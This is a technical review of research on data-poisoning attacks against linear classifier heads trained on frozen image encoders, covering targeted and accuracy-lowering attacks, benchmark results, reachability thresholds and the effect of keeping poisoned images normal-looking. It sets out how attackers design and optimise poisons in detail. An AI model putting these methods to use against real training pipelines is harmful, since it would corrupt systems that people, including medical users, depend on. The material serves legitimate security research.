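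Averaging also reduces an old weakness of these attacks, their dependence on one exact photograph of the target. Aghakhani and colleagues used pictures of cars on a turntable and aimed the poisons at the average feature vector of five views of the same car. With a frozen encoder and no additional poisons, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of the views it had not used, more than 16 percentage points better than when it aimed at one view.

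### A uniform benchmark

The success rates of around 50% come from one pair of classes, a generous limit on the noise and 18 substitutes. Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark to compare attacks under the same conditions. A fixed random seed gives every attack the same 100 cases, all with the noise limited to 8 out of 255. The attacker receives the weights of one encoder, and the benchmark tests the poisons on that encoder and on two others of different designs.

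The CIFAR-10 version is the test with 25 poisons among 2,500 images in which feature collision succeeded 22% of the time. The attacker has that test's ResNet-18, and the unknown encoders are a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. The other version uses TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The encoders were pretrained on half of the classes and the head trains on the other half, with 250 poisons. The success rates with frozen encoders were as follows:

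| Attack | CIFAR-10, encoder known | CIFAR-10, encoder unknown | TinyImageNet, encoder known | TinyImageNet, encoder unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

(An appendix to the same paper gives lower CIFAR-10 figures for two of the attacks. Feature collision has 16% and 3.5% there, and Convex Polytope has 24% and 4.5%.)

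Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest of the three attacks when the attacker has the encoder, but all three mostly fail when the attacker does not. Even the 7% success rate may overstate the poisons' effect on CIFAR-10. Clean heads on the two unknown encoders misclassify 20% to 25% of test pictures, so a random picture would fall into any given wrong class 2% to 3% of the time without an attack.

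Knowing the design of the victim's network doesn't help an attacker much without its weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues made the benchmark's published poisons on one ResNet-18. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested them on a second ResNet-18 with different weights, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 85% to 10%, about the same as on networks of other designs.

Most of the gap between these results and the earlier 50% probably comes from having one encoder instead of 18. Schwarzschild and colleagues also made poisons using several network designs at once, and these worked much better on encoders the attacker did not have. With 250 poisons in the CIFAR-10 version, feature collision using a single encoder succeeded 93% of the time when the victim used that encoder and 17% when it did not. Using several encoders, it succeeded 79% of the time when the victim used one of them and 69% when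 it did not. For Convex Polytope, using several encoders raised success on unknown ones from 5% to 37%.

In that test, plain collision did better than Convex Polytope, the attack designed to replace it. With 50 poisons the two were about equal, at 19.5% for collision and 22% for Convex Polytope. Zhu and colleagues' finding that surrounding the target works better than matching it therefore seems to depend on having few poisons, or on other conditions of their experiment.

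If the victim downloads a public encoder and the attacker can guess which one, the columns for a known encoder apply. If there are only a few plausible candidates, the attacker can download all of them and make poisons that work on each. The substitutes then include the victim's actual encoder, so keeping the choice secret protects the victim much less than the columns for an unknown encoder suggest.

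### How much success depends on the target

An average success rate can hide large differences between cases. Aghakhani and colleagues ran Bullseye Polytope on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair and eight frozen victims, and 40.83% of attempts succeeded. Only 59 of 360 attempts to have a target labelled "airplane" succeeded, and none of the 40 attempts to have a ship labelled "frog" did. Attempts to have a frog labelled "ship", the pair Zhu and colleagues had chosen at random, succeeded 35 times out of 40. That result used only five frogs, and the rate over 50 frogs was 47.25%, so even within one pair of classes, success depends heavily on which images are tested.

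Xu and colleagues study this variation directly, in a paper first posted in 2025 and revised in September 2026. In their frozen-encoder experiment, feature collision almost never worked on the highest-ranked pictures, those that clean heads had classified most confidently during training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of them, and on 94.7% of the lowest-ranked. The stronger attack therefore threatens even pictures that the head finds easy, though only about half of them. (Xu and colleagues left out Convex Polytope because one attack took more than an hour, against 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope.)

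They examined the spread in more detail for networks trained from scratch, without a frozen encoder. They used gradient matching, an attack in which the poisons are designed so that training on them moves the network's weights in the direction that would misclassify the target. They took 100 pictures of aeroplanes and tried to get each misclassified as each of the nine other classes, giving 900 target-class pairs. For each pair they trained eight networks with 1% of the data poisoned. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but the rate varied widely between pairs. The attack succeeded in all eight runs for 58.67% of the pairs, and in fewer than 40% of the runs for 17.44%.

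A larger poisoning budget did not remove the difference between hard and easy targets. Attacks on ten of the hardest targets succeeded 63.8% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and 72.5% with 5%. Attacks on ten of the easiest succeeded 70% of the time with only 0.1% poisoned. Xu and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the budget each target requires, which helps distinguish targets that the ranking places close together.

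The ranking captures differences that the final network's confidence misses. In one comparison, pictures with 99.99% final confidence but a less steady training history were about twice as easy to attack as the highest-ranked ones. But the ranking has limits. Over 200 randomly chosen targets, rank correlated weakly with attack success for gradient matching (−0.14) and moderately for Bullseye Polytope (−0.51). On TinyImageNet the ranking did not work consistently, which Xu and colleagues attribute to networks that had not learned their training data well.

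The percentages for the 900 pairs can't be assumed to hold for frozen encoders, where the attack, training and target selection were all different. But both experiments show that success depends heavily on the target. The older averages, 60% for retrained networks (Shafahi and colleagues) and 50% for frozen ones (Zhu and colleagues), could each come from targets that are all moderately vulnerable, or from a mixture in which the attack nearly always succeeds on some targets and nearly always fails on others. The mixture seems more likely. If so, two papers that sampled different targets could report quite different success rates for equally good attacks, particularly with 50 targets or fewer.

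### Poisons meant to lower overall accuracy

There is much less evidence on whether indiscriminate poisons still work on a different encoder. Lu and colleagues report one test in *SaTML Rebuttal*, their reply to the reviewers of their paper. They used Gradient Canceling to make 1,500 poisons for the ResNet-18, with no limit on the pixel values. The poisons lowered test accuracy by 29.54 percentage points on that encoder, and by 6.23 points when the victim trained a head on a pretrained ResNet-50 instead.

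A large drop is to be expected, because Gradient Canceling targets one particular bad head. For the ResNet-18, that head has 512 weights per class. A head on a ResNet-50 has 2,048, so the targeted head does not exist there, and any remaining harm is a side effect.

The remaining 6.23 points may be a poor guide to the effect of more realistic poisons. These images look like noise to people, and their values are about a hundred times larger than those of clean images. Inputs that extreme might disturb a head on almost any encoder. Poisons within the normal range could lose more of their effect on a second encoder, or lose less if they rely on image features that many encoders share.

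## Which linear heads poisoned features can produce

To lower accuracy on test images in general, Lu and colleagues start from a head that performs badly, the target head ω̂, and work out which poisoned feature vectors ζ would make training produce it. They start from a head because this kind of attack has no single target photograph to copy or surround.

At this stage, the dataset consists of feature vectors, and the poisoned ones can take any values. A real attacker can't choose the features freely, because the victim computes them from images. The results still give a rough upper limit on what a feature-targeted attack can achieve, since images whose features only approximate ζ will normally do less damage than ζ itself.

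### Overwriting the head

To find a target head, Lu and colleagues use GradPC, short for gradient-based parameter corruption. The method comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, who wanted to measure how fragile a trained network's weights are. They changed the weights directly, with no poisons and no retraining. If g is the gradient of the loss at the trained weights ω, and the change may have length ε_w, the change that raises the loss fastest is a step along the gradient:

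ω̂ = ω + ε_w · g / ‖g‖

For small steps the loss rises by about ε_w‖g‖. A random step of the same length changes the loss far less, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to g. Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of step on a ResNet-34 with 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Moving every weight by 0.001 in the direction of the gradient's sign lowered accuracy to 36.1%, while random changes of the same size lowered it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

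The formula works only if the gradient is nonzero. The gradient would be zero at the exact minimum of the training loss, but ordinary training stops a little short of it, so the gradient still has a direction.

Lu and colleagues take a single step of this kind on the linear head alone, with ε_w set to 1. The resulting head labels 53.00% of test images correctly in the same-data setting and 49.53% in the transfer setting, which is 36.71 and 43.50 percentage points lower than the clean heads. The poisons are meant to reproduce as much of this drop as possible.

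An older way of choosing the target takes more account of whether training could reach it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, look for "decoy parameters" that have a high test error but a low loss on the clean training data. If the loss on the clean data is high, training will probably find other weights that fit the mixture of clean and poisoned data better. They get decoys by adding held-out examples with flipped labels to the clean data and training on the result. GradPC does not check whether training could reach its target, and it yields very harmful heads, some of which no small set of poisons can produce.

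### Making the gradient vanish at the target

Gradient Canceling adjusts the poisons until the training gradient is zero at ω̂. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) introduced it in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, as a refinement of Koh and colleagues' attack. Write g(μ) for the average gradient over the clean feature vectors at ω̂, and g(ζ) for the average over the poisoned ones. The condition is

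g(μ) + ε_d · g(ζ) = 0

The clean gradient g(μ) is nonzero because ω̂ is a bad head that a step of training on clean data would improve. The poisons must supply an equal and opposite gradient, so each poison must contribute a larger share when there are fewer of them.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for an example with feature vector h, with respect to the weights of class k, is (p_k − y_k)h. The head gives class k probability p_k, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. During training, a poison labelled "dog" therefore moves the dog weights towards its feature vector and the other classes' weights away from it. The effect is strong when the head gives "dog" a low probability and fades as that probability approaches one.

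For ten classes and 512 features, the condition amounts to 5,120 equations, one per weight. At a fraction of 0.03, the attacker has 1,500 poisons of 512 numbers each, or 768,000 numbers to adjust, and minimises

½‖g(μ) + ε_d · g(ζ)‖²

by gradient descent on ζ. The poisons start as the feature vectors of randomly chosen clean images and keep those images' labels. The attacker computes g(μ) only once, since neither the clean data nor ω̂ changes. Each round then computes the poisons' gradient at ω̂ and moves the poisoned vectors so that the sum shrinks. Lu and colleagues run up to 2,000 rounds, and only afterwards train a new head on the mixture to see what the poisons do.

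An attack runs much faster if it doesn't have to differentiate through the victim's training. Koh and colleagues timed their fixed-target attack against one that does, using a linear classifier for the Enron spam dataset. Their attack reached a test error of 17% in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while the other took 286 minutes, even with a graphics card.

A zero gradient is enough because the head's loss is convex. Let L be the loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so for any other head ω

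L(ω) ≥ L(ω̂) + ∇L(ω̂) · (ω − ω̂) = L(ω̂)

and no head fits the mixture better than ω̂. Other heads can tie with it. Adding the same vector to all ten classes' weights, for example, changes none of the probabilities. But if the feature vectors span the whole space, all the tied heads make the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. (If the victim also penalises large weights, the attacker has to add the gradient of the penalty to the sum.)

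The argument fails for a network trained end to end, because a zero gradient may mark a saddle point or a local minimum that training never reaches. The attacker's calculation is more reliable in this respect when the encoder is frozen.

Gradient Canceling can still stall before the gradient reaches zero. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, give a slower method that adds poisons one at a time. At each step they add the example on which the current model's loss most exceeds the target model's, then retrain. They proved that, for convex models, the trained model approaches any attainable target as the number of poisons grows. Gradient Canceling remains a standard baseline, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses it as the baseline for attacks on overall accuracy.

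### The smallest fraction that can produce a given head

Lu, Kamath and Yu proved that many target heads have no solution, even with 768,000 adjustable numbers and only 5,120 equations. They call a head reachable at a given poisoning fraction if some set of poisons makes the gradient zero at that head. For two classes, they found the exact condition for a head to be reachable.

Suppose a linear head with a single weight vector w classifies examples as "dog" or "fish". Let the signed feature vector x be an example's feature vector if it is labelled "dog", and the negative of that vector if it is labelled "fish". Then t = w·x is positive when the head's prediction matches the label and negative when it does not. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and its gradient with respect to w is −x/(1 + e^t).

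Now take the inner product of the zero-gradient condition with w, which means multiplying matching entries and adding them up:

⟨w, g(μ)⟩ + ε_d · ⟨w, g(ζ)⟩ = 0

Each poison contributes −t/(1 + e^t) to the second inner product. The attacker can make this number as large as desired by choosing a very negative t, but cannot push it below about −0.2785. If t is close to zero, the numerator is small. If t is large, the exponential in the denominator takes over. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^t(t − 1) = 1, whose solution is t = 1 + W(1/e) ≈ 1.2785, and at that point the contribution is exactly −W(1/e). (W is Lambert's function: W(z) is the number that gives z when multiplied by its own exponential.)

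When the clean term ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is positive, the poisons can cancel it only if there are enough of them. The fraction must be at least

τ = max( ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e), 0 ), with W(1/e) ≈ 0.2785

Below τ, no algorithm can produce the head, however cleverly it chooses the poisons.

The numerator is the rate at which the clean loss rises when all the weights are scaled up together. For a bad head it is usually positive, because larger weights make the wrong answers more confident. Training on the clean data alone would shrink such a head's weights, so the poisons have to counteract the shrinking. The bound on t/(1 + e^t) limits how much any one poison can contribute. A poison that the target head misclassifies works against the attacker because it also shrinks the weights. A poison is most effective when the target head gives its assigned label a probability of about 78%.

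If the features may take any value, a poisoning fraction of τ is also sufficient. The attacker can give every poison the same feature vector, x = α·g(μ), a multiple of the clean gradient. The poisoned gradient then points directly against the clean one, and the attacker chooses α so that their lengths match. If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is positive, a suitable α exists exactly when the poisoning fraction is at least τ.

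If the features are restricted in any way, the attacker still needs a fraction of at least τ and may need more. Even the constant in an ordinary head imposes such a restriction, because it acts as a weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, which the attacker can't change.

The threshold comes from the shape of the loss. In least-squares regression, an example's gradient grows without limit as its error grows, so any positive fraction of poisoned examples can produce any target. Lu, Kamath and Yu confirmed this on two-dimensional synthetic data. Their attack reached the same target at every fraction they tried, but the poisons lay farther from the clean data when the fraction was smaller.

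### An example with one feature

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, which is 1 for every dog and −1 for every fish. All clean examples then have a signed feature of 1, and any positive weight classifies them correctly. The attacker wants the weight to be −0.1, which gets every clean picture wrong. At that weight

g(μ) = −1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ −0.525

⟨w, g(μ)⟩ ≈ (−0.1) × (−0.525) = 0.0525

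τ ≈ 0.0525 / 0.2785 ≈ 0.19

The attacker therefore needs at least 19 poisons for every 100 clean pictures, and 19 are enough only if every poison has t ≈ 1.28. At a weight of −0.1, that means a signed feature of about −12.8. Such a poison could be a picture labelled "dog" whose feature lies on the fish side, nearly 13 times as far out as any real fish. Each poison's gradient is 12.8/(1 + e^1.28), or about 2.78, and 0.19 times 2.78 cancels the clean gradient of −0.525, apart from rounding.

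Now suppose that poisons may not exceed magnitude 1, the size of the clean features. The best choice is then a signed feature of −1, for example a picture labelled "dog" with the feature of an ordinary fish. Its gradient is 1/(1 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.475, so the attacker needs a fraction of 0.525/0.475, or about 1.1. The poisons have to outnumber the clean pictures. Other positions give these values:

| Signed feature of each poison | Fraction needed for a weight of −0.1 |
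|---|---|
| −1 | 1.11 |
| −2 | 0.58 |
| −5 | 0.28 |
| −12.8 | 0.19 |
| −30 | 0.37 |

Moving the poisons beyond −12.8 is counterproductive, because the target head then agrees with their labels so confidently that their gradients shrink.

An attacker limited to a fraction of 0.03 can still make the model misclassify every clean picture by aiming for a weaker head, with a weight of about −0.0166, whose threshold is 0.03. With so few poisons, each one has to offset the gradients of 33 clean pictures, which requires a signed feature of about −77. Under the magnitude limit of 1, the attacker cannot reach any negative weight, however small, without adding more poisons than there are clean pictures.

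The example, in which the two classes do not vary at all, is an extreme case of a more general result. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that linear classifiers on Gaussian data can resist poisoning when the classes are well separated, each class varies little, and the set of permitted poisons is small. Good encoders tend to produce compact, well-separated classes, so the result gives some reason for optimism about frozen encoders, provided something keeps the poisoned features within bounds.

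### More than two classes

For c classes, W((c−1)/e) replaces W(1/e) in the formula. With ten classes, W((c−1)/e) is about 1.10, roughly four times the two-class value, so the threshold is about a quarter as high for the same numerator.

The proof again reduces the full condition to a single equation. For each example, the equation uses the average of the class scores, weighted by the head's probabilities, minus the score of the labelled class. The lowest value a poison can give this quantity is −W((c−1)/e), which occurs when all the other classes have equal scores at a specific distance below the labelled one. With ten classes and a poison fraction of 0.03, poisoning can produce the target head only if the clean average of this quantity is at most 0.03 × 1.10 = 0.033.

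Satisfying one equation does not guarantee the other 5,119, so with more than two classes the head is unreachable below the threshold τ and may still be unreachable above it. Repeating a single feature vector is also generally no longer enough. The attacker needs at least as many different vectors as the rank of the clean gradient, where the gradient is written as a matrix with one column per class. With ten classes, this rank can be as high as nine.

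The formula also applies to targeted attacks. Xu and colleagues' lower bound for each target picture is this threshold. Without making any poisons, they change the clean weights until the model gives the picture the attacker's label, then compute τ for the changed weights.

### Large drops in accuracy below the threshold

Lu, Kamath and Yu tested the two-class threshold on a synthetic dataset with two features and 200 points, on which logistic regression classifies every point correctly. They chose many target heads that misclassify every point and ran Gradient Canceling at different poisoning fractions. The attack reduced accuracy to zero exactly when the fraction was at least τ. The threshold was less precise with ten features and with handwritten digits. They attribute this mainly to the optimisation, which converges less easily in higher dimensions.

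A test with ten classes shows how much harm an attacker can do without reaching the target. The dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the model was a logistic regression on the raw pixels, which is a linear head whose features are the pixels themselves. It classified 92.35% of test images correctly, and overwriting it with GradPC cost 70.87 points. For this target the two-class formula gives τ = 1.15, and the ten-class formula gives about 0.29. (Lu, Kamath and Yu report the two-class value even for ten classes, because it predicted their results better, but only the ten-class value is a proven limit there.) With no limit on the pixel values, the poisons had these effects:

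| Poisoning fraction | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 22.97 |
| 0.1 | 63.83 |
| 1 | 67.01 |
| 1.15 | 69.66 |

At a fraction of 0.1 the target is provably unreachable, yet the poisons did 90% as much damage as overwriting the head. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score, so many different heads are about as bad as ω̂, and training only has to reach one of them. Koh and colleagues similarly found that aiming for a very harmful but unattainable target sometimes worked better than exactly reaching a less harmful one.

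The retrained head can even be less accurate than the target. Lu, Kamath and Yu halved all the weights of the MNIST target, which makes it less confident but changes none of its predictions. This lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54. The accuracy drop at a poisoning fraction of 0.03 nearly doubled, to 44.11 points. At a fraction of 1 it reached 79.55 points, compared with the 70.87 points that the target head itself would produce.

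Three clean examples, two positive and one negative, illustrate the effect of confidence. They are placed so that the best head gives "positive" a probability of two thirds everywhere. Clean training produces this head, so it needs no poison. A head with doubled weights also always answers "positive", but with a probability of 80%, and its threshold is about 0.67. An attacker who only wants wrong answers should therefore choose a target head that gives them with low confidence.

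Limits on the features matter in practice as well as in the one-feature example. When Lu, Kamath and Yu clipped the MNIST poisons to the range of the clean pixels, the drop at a fraction of 1 shrank from 67.01 points to 28.99.

They also describe a way to choose a target for a given budget. The attacker makes several heads with GradPC, using different step sizes, and discards those whose threshold is above the available fraction. The attacker then runs Gradient Canceling on the rest and keeps the heads for which the objective falls below a tenth of its starting value. Of these, the attacker picks the one that does the most damage on validation data.

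### Results with features from frozen encoders

When Lu and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling on encoder features, a fraction of 0.03 was enough to do almost as much damage as overwriting the head. They repeated the test with several encoders and downstream tasks:

| Encoder and task | Clean accuracy | Drop from overwriting the head (points) | Drop from poisoned features at 0.03 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
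| ResNet-18, same-data, CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 36.71 | 36.61 |
| ResNet-50, transfer to CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 43.50 | 43.02 |
| Vision transformer, transfer to CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 46.53 | 46.51 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, transfer to CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 44.51 | 42.99 |
| ResNet-50, transfer to CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 38.50 | 37.99 |
| ResNet-50, transfer to PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 50.12 | 50.00 |

PatchCamelyon consists of microscope images of lymph nodes, which the head classifies as with or without cancer. Lu and colleagues used 5,000 training images, so the attack needed only 150 poisoned feature vectors. Accuracy fell to about 29%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the poisoned head had learned something close to the opposite of the correct classification.

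If an attacker could choose the features freely, a 3% budget of 1,500 poisons would ruin a linear head even on a good encoder. A better encoder does not prevent this, since the vision transformer has the highest clean accuracy of the six encoders and still loses 46.51 points. Inherent robustness of the linear head therefore does not explain why realistic poisons are weak.

Near-equal accuracy does not show that training reached ω̂. Lu and colleagues do not report the threshold τ for any of these heads, so their results don't show whether 0.03 was above or below it. For the two-class PatchCamelyon head, the formula would nearly answer this question.

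The retrained heads seem to differ from their targets. In the same-data setting, the drop was 36.68 points at a fraction of 0.1, 35.62 at 0.5 and 37.56 at 1, whereas a head that made the same predictions as ω̂ would have given 36.71 every time. In *SaTML Rebuttal*, Lu and colleagues describe the target head's drop as an upper bound on what Gradient Canceling can do, but the 37.56-point drop is slightly above it. In the transfer setting, the drop was 43.02 at all four fractions. The attack also stops early once its objective falls below 1, when the gradient can still have a length of 1.4. Even when the remaining gradient is small, the minimum of a convex loss can be some distance away if the loss is nearly flat in that direction.

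The thresholds from the earlier paper also suggest that 0.03 may have been too little to reach these targets exactly. For that paper's MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, the two-class formula gave values between 0.98 and 2.48, which correspond to about 0.25 to 0.63 for ten classes. However, these values are a weak guide to the heads on frozen encoders, because they came from targets for other models and halving the weights can halve τ.

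The poisoned features were not extreme in size, unlike the pixel values of the unconstrained poisoned images. They were only about 4% larger than clean features at a fraction of 0.03, and they stayed within the normal range at fractions of 0.2 and above.

The small size of the poisoned features is compatible with the one-feature example, because that example is harder for the attacker in two ways. Its target head gets every clean picture wrong, whereas the same-data target still gets 53% right. It also has only one direction in which a poison can differ from the clean data, while a 512-dimensional space has many directions in which clean features hardly vary. A feature vector of ordinary length can therefore be very unusual in its direction or in its combination with its label. For example, it could be labelled "dog" but lie deep among the cats, or it could have a pattern of values that no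 photograph produces. The 4% figure measures neither, so it is a poor guide to whether the attacker can find a matching image.

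## Direct attacks on the input and the cost of keeping images normal

A real attacker can only supply images, since the victim's encoder computes the features. The most direct approach is to adjust the pixels to damage the trained head, passing each candidate image through the frozen encoder. Lu and colleagues adapted two existing attacks in this way and call them input-space attacks.

### Following the total derivative

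Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA) has no target head. It follows the total derivative from the nested problem, which measures how a small change to the poisons would affect the loss on held-out clean data after training has responded. Each round has two steps, with step size η:

ν ← ν + η · D_ν l₁

ω ← ω − η · ∇_ω l₂

The first step changes the poisons in the direction that raises the attacker's loss l₁. The second trains the head a little on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so that the next derivative is computed with an up-to-date head.

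The total derivative contains the inverse of the head's curvature matrix. TGDA avoids computing this inverse. It needs only the vector v that solves

∇_ωω l₂ · v = ∇_ω l₁

and the conjugate gradient method finds v by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Automatic differentiation supplies these products without writing out the matrix, at a cost proportional to the number of weights.

The formula for the total derivative is strictly valid only when the head is fully trained, but TGDA applies it while the head is still training. The attack's effect therefore depends on the number of training steps between changes to the poisons. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, which introduced the attack, tested this on logistic regression for MNIST at a poisoning fraction of 0.03. Accuracy fell by 2.79 percentage points with 20 training steps per change, by 2.38 with one,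 and by only 0.05 with none.

In that version, the attacker trains a small autoencoder that takes a clean image and its label and outputs a poison. Because the attack adjusts the autoencoder's weights instead of each poison separately, the running time does not grow with the number of poisons. The attacker first trains the autoencoder to reproduce clean images, so that the poisons start out looking normal. Skipping this step made the images look abnormal and cut the accuracy drop from 2.79 points to 0.26. The attack is still slow on large networks. Poisoning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with all its layers training, took 162 hours on eight graphics cards and lowered accuracy by 5.54 points. For the frozen encoder, Lu and colleagues modified the same code to train only the head.

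### Gradient Canceling on pixels

Gradient Canceling (GC) works towards a fixed target head ω̂ by making the training gradient zero there. When the attacker adjusts images instead of feature vectors, the objective becomes

½‖g(μ) + ε_d · g(f(ν))‖²

where g is the average gradient at ω̂ over the clean or the poisoned data. The only new element is the encoder f. To find out how to change a picture x, the attacker first computes the gradient of the objective with respect to its feature vector h, then carries it back through the encoder:

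∇_x = J_f(x)ᵀ ∇_h

J_f(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixel values. For the ResNet-18, it has 512 rows and 3,072 columns, and its entries depend on the image.

With 1,500 poisons, the attacker can adjust about 4.6 million colour values, six times as many values as in the attack on free feature vectors. If the direct attack does less damage, it is not because the attacker has too few values to adjust.

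### Two constraints on the images

Neither attack, as described so far, requires the poisons to look like anything. To make them plausible, Lu and colleagues added two constraints. The first clips every pixel value to the range found in clean images. The second adds a penalty for departing from the base images μ′, so GC now minimises

½‖g(μ) + ε_d · g(f(ν))‖² + ½‖ν − μ′‖²

*SaTML Rebuttal* gives the clean range as −2.4291 to 2.7537. These are normalised colour values, which the training code computes by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The lower limit corresponds to no red and the upper limit to full blue. If the same limits apply to all three channels, a red value can exceed full brightness by about 5%, so even the constrained poisons may not be quite valid images.

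The attackers' images also enter the training set after this conversion, not as image files. The unconstrained attack depends on this, because an ordinary image file cannot store a colour value a hundred times brighter than white. Someone who only posts pictures online could not deliver such poisons. The attacker would have to insert numerical data directly into the victim's training pipeline, and the victim would have to accept the data without checking its range.

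### Results for the two attacks

For each test, Lu and colleagues made the poisons, kept the labels of the base images, and trained a new head for 100 passes on the clean and poisoned data together. Both heads classify CIFAR-10, on the ResNet-18 in the same-data setting and on the ResNet-50 in the transfer setting. The entries are drops in test accuracy, in percentage points:

| Attack | Same-data, 0.03 | Same-data, 1 | Transfer, 0.03 | Transfer, 1 |
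|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA, no constraints | 4.28 | 19.33 | 5.19 | 20.10 |
| TGDA, with constraints | 2.19 | 11.05 | 3.32 | 13.06 |
| GC, no constraints | 29.54 | 36.56 | 39.35 | 43.55 |
| GC, with constraints | 2.50 | 14.38 | 4.40 | 16.98 |
| Overwriting the head | 36.56 | 36.56 | 43.64 | 43.64 |

Without constraints, GC is a much stronger attack than TGDA. With 1,500 poisons, it does 81% as much damage as overwriting the head in the same-data setting and 90% as much in the transfer setting. The constraints remove almost all of GC's advantage. In the same-data setting, they reduce GC's damage by 92% and TGDA's by about half, leaving the two attacks within a third of a point of each other.

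Adding more poisons does not help the constrained attack much at first. Going from 1,500 to 5,000 poisons raises the same-data drop for GC only from 2.50 to 2.66 points. With 25,000 poisons, the drop is 9.41 points. The damage is substantial at a fraction of 1, but few attackers could contribute that much data.

The unconstrained GC images look like noise, with no trace of the dog or ship they started from. At a fraction of 0.03, their values are about 100 times as large as those of clean images in the same-data setting and about 290 times as large in the transfer setting. At a fraction of 1, they are about 5 and 14 times as large, respectively. With fewer poisons, each one has to cancel a larger share of the clean gradient.

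The pattern is similar for other encoders. At a fraction of 0.03, unconstrained GC lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 40.12 points for a vision transformer and 41.20 points for a CLIP image encoder. With constraints, the drops were 4.28 and 4.39 points. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the constraints reduced the drop from 36.78 to 3.29 points. *SaTML Rebuttal* mentions an early trial with InceptionV3 that gave the same findings, although that encoder supports only about 78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

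The exception is PatchCamelyon, the set of lymph-node images, where constrained GC still lowered accuracy by 11.03 points with only 150 poisons. Lu and colleagues suggest that a large difference between the pretraining images and the task makes a head more vulnerable, and microscope images do look very different from the photographs in ImageNet. But the experiment does not isolate the cause, because this task also has just two classes and 5,000 training images, and the clean head already misclassifies a fifth of the test set.

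### Why normal-looking images do so little damage

Part of the difficulty is that the two terms of the constrained objective pull against each other. A simplified model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the attacker has to cancel a gradient of size G with N poisons, and moving any one picture by a distance u changes the total gradient by s·u. The attacker then minimises

½(G − s·Σu_j)² + ½Σu_j²

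By symmetry, every picture moves the same distance, and the gradient remaining at the best solution is G/(1 + Ns²). If s is 0.01, for example, Ns² is 0.15 with 1,500 poisons, so 87% of the gradient remains and the attack has little effect. With 50,000 poisons, Ns² is 5 and only 17% remains.

Without the penalty, the attacker can always cancel the whole gradient by moving each picture a distance of G/(Ns). This distance is 33 times as large for 1,500 poisons as for 50,000. In the experiments, the ratio of pixel magnitudes was about 20, which roughly fits the model's explanation of why small poisoning fractions lead to extreme images. The model also explains how an attack can succeed almost completely without the penalty and fail with it, even though the underlying optimisation is easy.

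The optimisation is difficult for a real encoder because s is not constant. The pixels affect the head only through f, a fixed nonlinear function with many layers. The derivatives in J_f(x) describe how the features respond to very small changes in the current image, and they can change substantially after a few steps. A change that seems to help may then stop helping, and the attack can stall at a poor set of images even when better ones exist nearby. The 1,500 poisons also have to be chosen together, since the objective depends on the sum of their gradients.

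The attacker also faces nonlinear layers when all the layers train, but the poisons can then influence what those layers compute after retraining. Retraining doesn't change a frozen encoder, so the poisons have to produce harmful features through the encoder as it is.

The figures for constrained GC are low, but other normal-looking images can do more harm than the ones it finds. The feature-matching attack in *SaTML Rebuttal*, which first chooses the features and then searches for images, reaches 6.30 points at a fraction of 0.03 in the same-data setting while keeping pixels in the normal range. *SaTML Rebuttal* also concedes that a better optimisation method might improve the direct attack, and leaves this to future work.

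The comparison between the two attacks isn't exact, because each weighs damage against similarity to the base image differently. Lu and colleagues also report the constrained direct attack at only one penalty strength, and always with both constraints together, so their results don't show how much damage a slightly weaker penalty would allow, or whether the attack would have done more damage with clipping alone.

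### Comparison with networks whose layers all train

Lu and colleagues argue that realistic poisons are much harder to make for a frozen encoder than for a model trained end to end. They report that the constraints reduced GC's effect by 27.04 points in the same-data setting, compared with about 10 points in the earlier work on end-to-end training.

The second figure is a poor match for the first. In that earlier work, Lu, Kamath and Yu give clipped results only for MNIST, and they clipped the pixels without adding a distance penalty. At a fraction of 0.03, the clipped result closest to a 10-point drop is for logistic regression on raw pixels, which uses no encoder. Clipping reduced that drop from 22.79 to 11.28 points. For the two neural networks, clipping reduced the drop from 6.10 to 3.25 points and from 9.55 to 5.87.

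It is fairer to compare proportions, because an attack that does only 9.55 points of damage cannot lose 27 points. Clipping removed between 39% and 51% of the damage in the three MNIST models, while both constraints together removed 92% of the damage with the frozen ResNet-18. The difference is still large, though some of it could come from the added penalty or the change of dataset.

TGDA can be compared across the two settings on CIFAR-10 itself. When all layers of a ResNet-18 were trained and the autoencoder started from copies of clean images, the attack lowered accuracy by 5.54 points at a poisoning fraction of 0.03 and by 17.21 points at a fraction of 1. With a frozen encoder and both constraints, it lowered accuracy by 2.19 and 11.05 points at the same fractions. The conditions differ here too, but these results also suggest that normal-looking poisons do less harm when the encoder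 is frozen.

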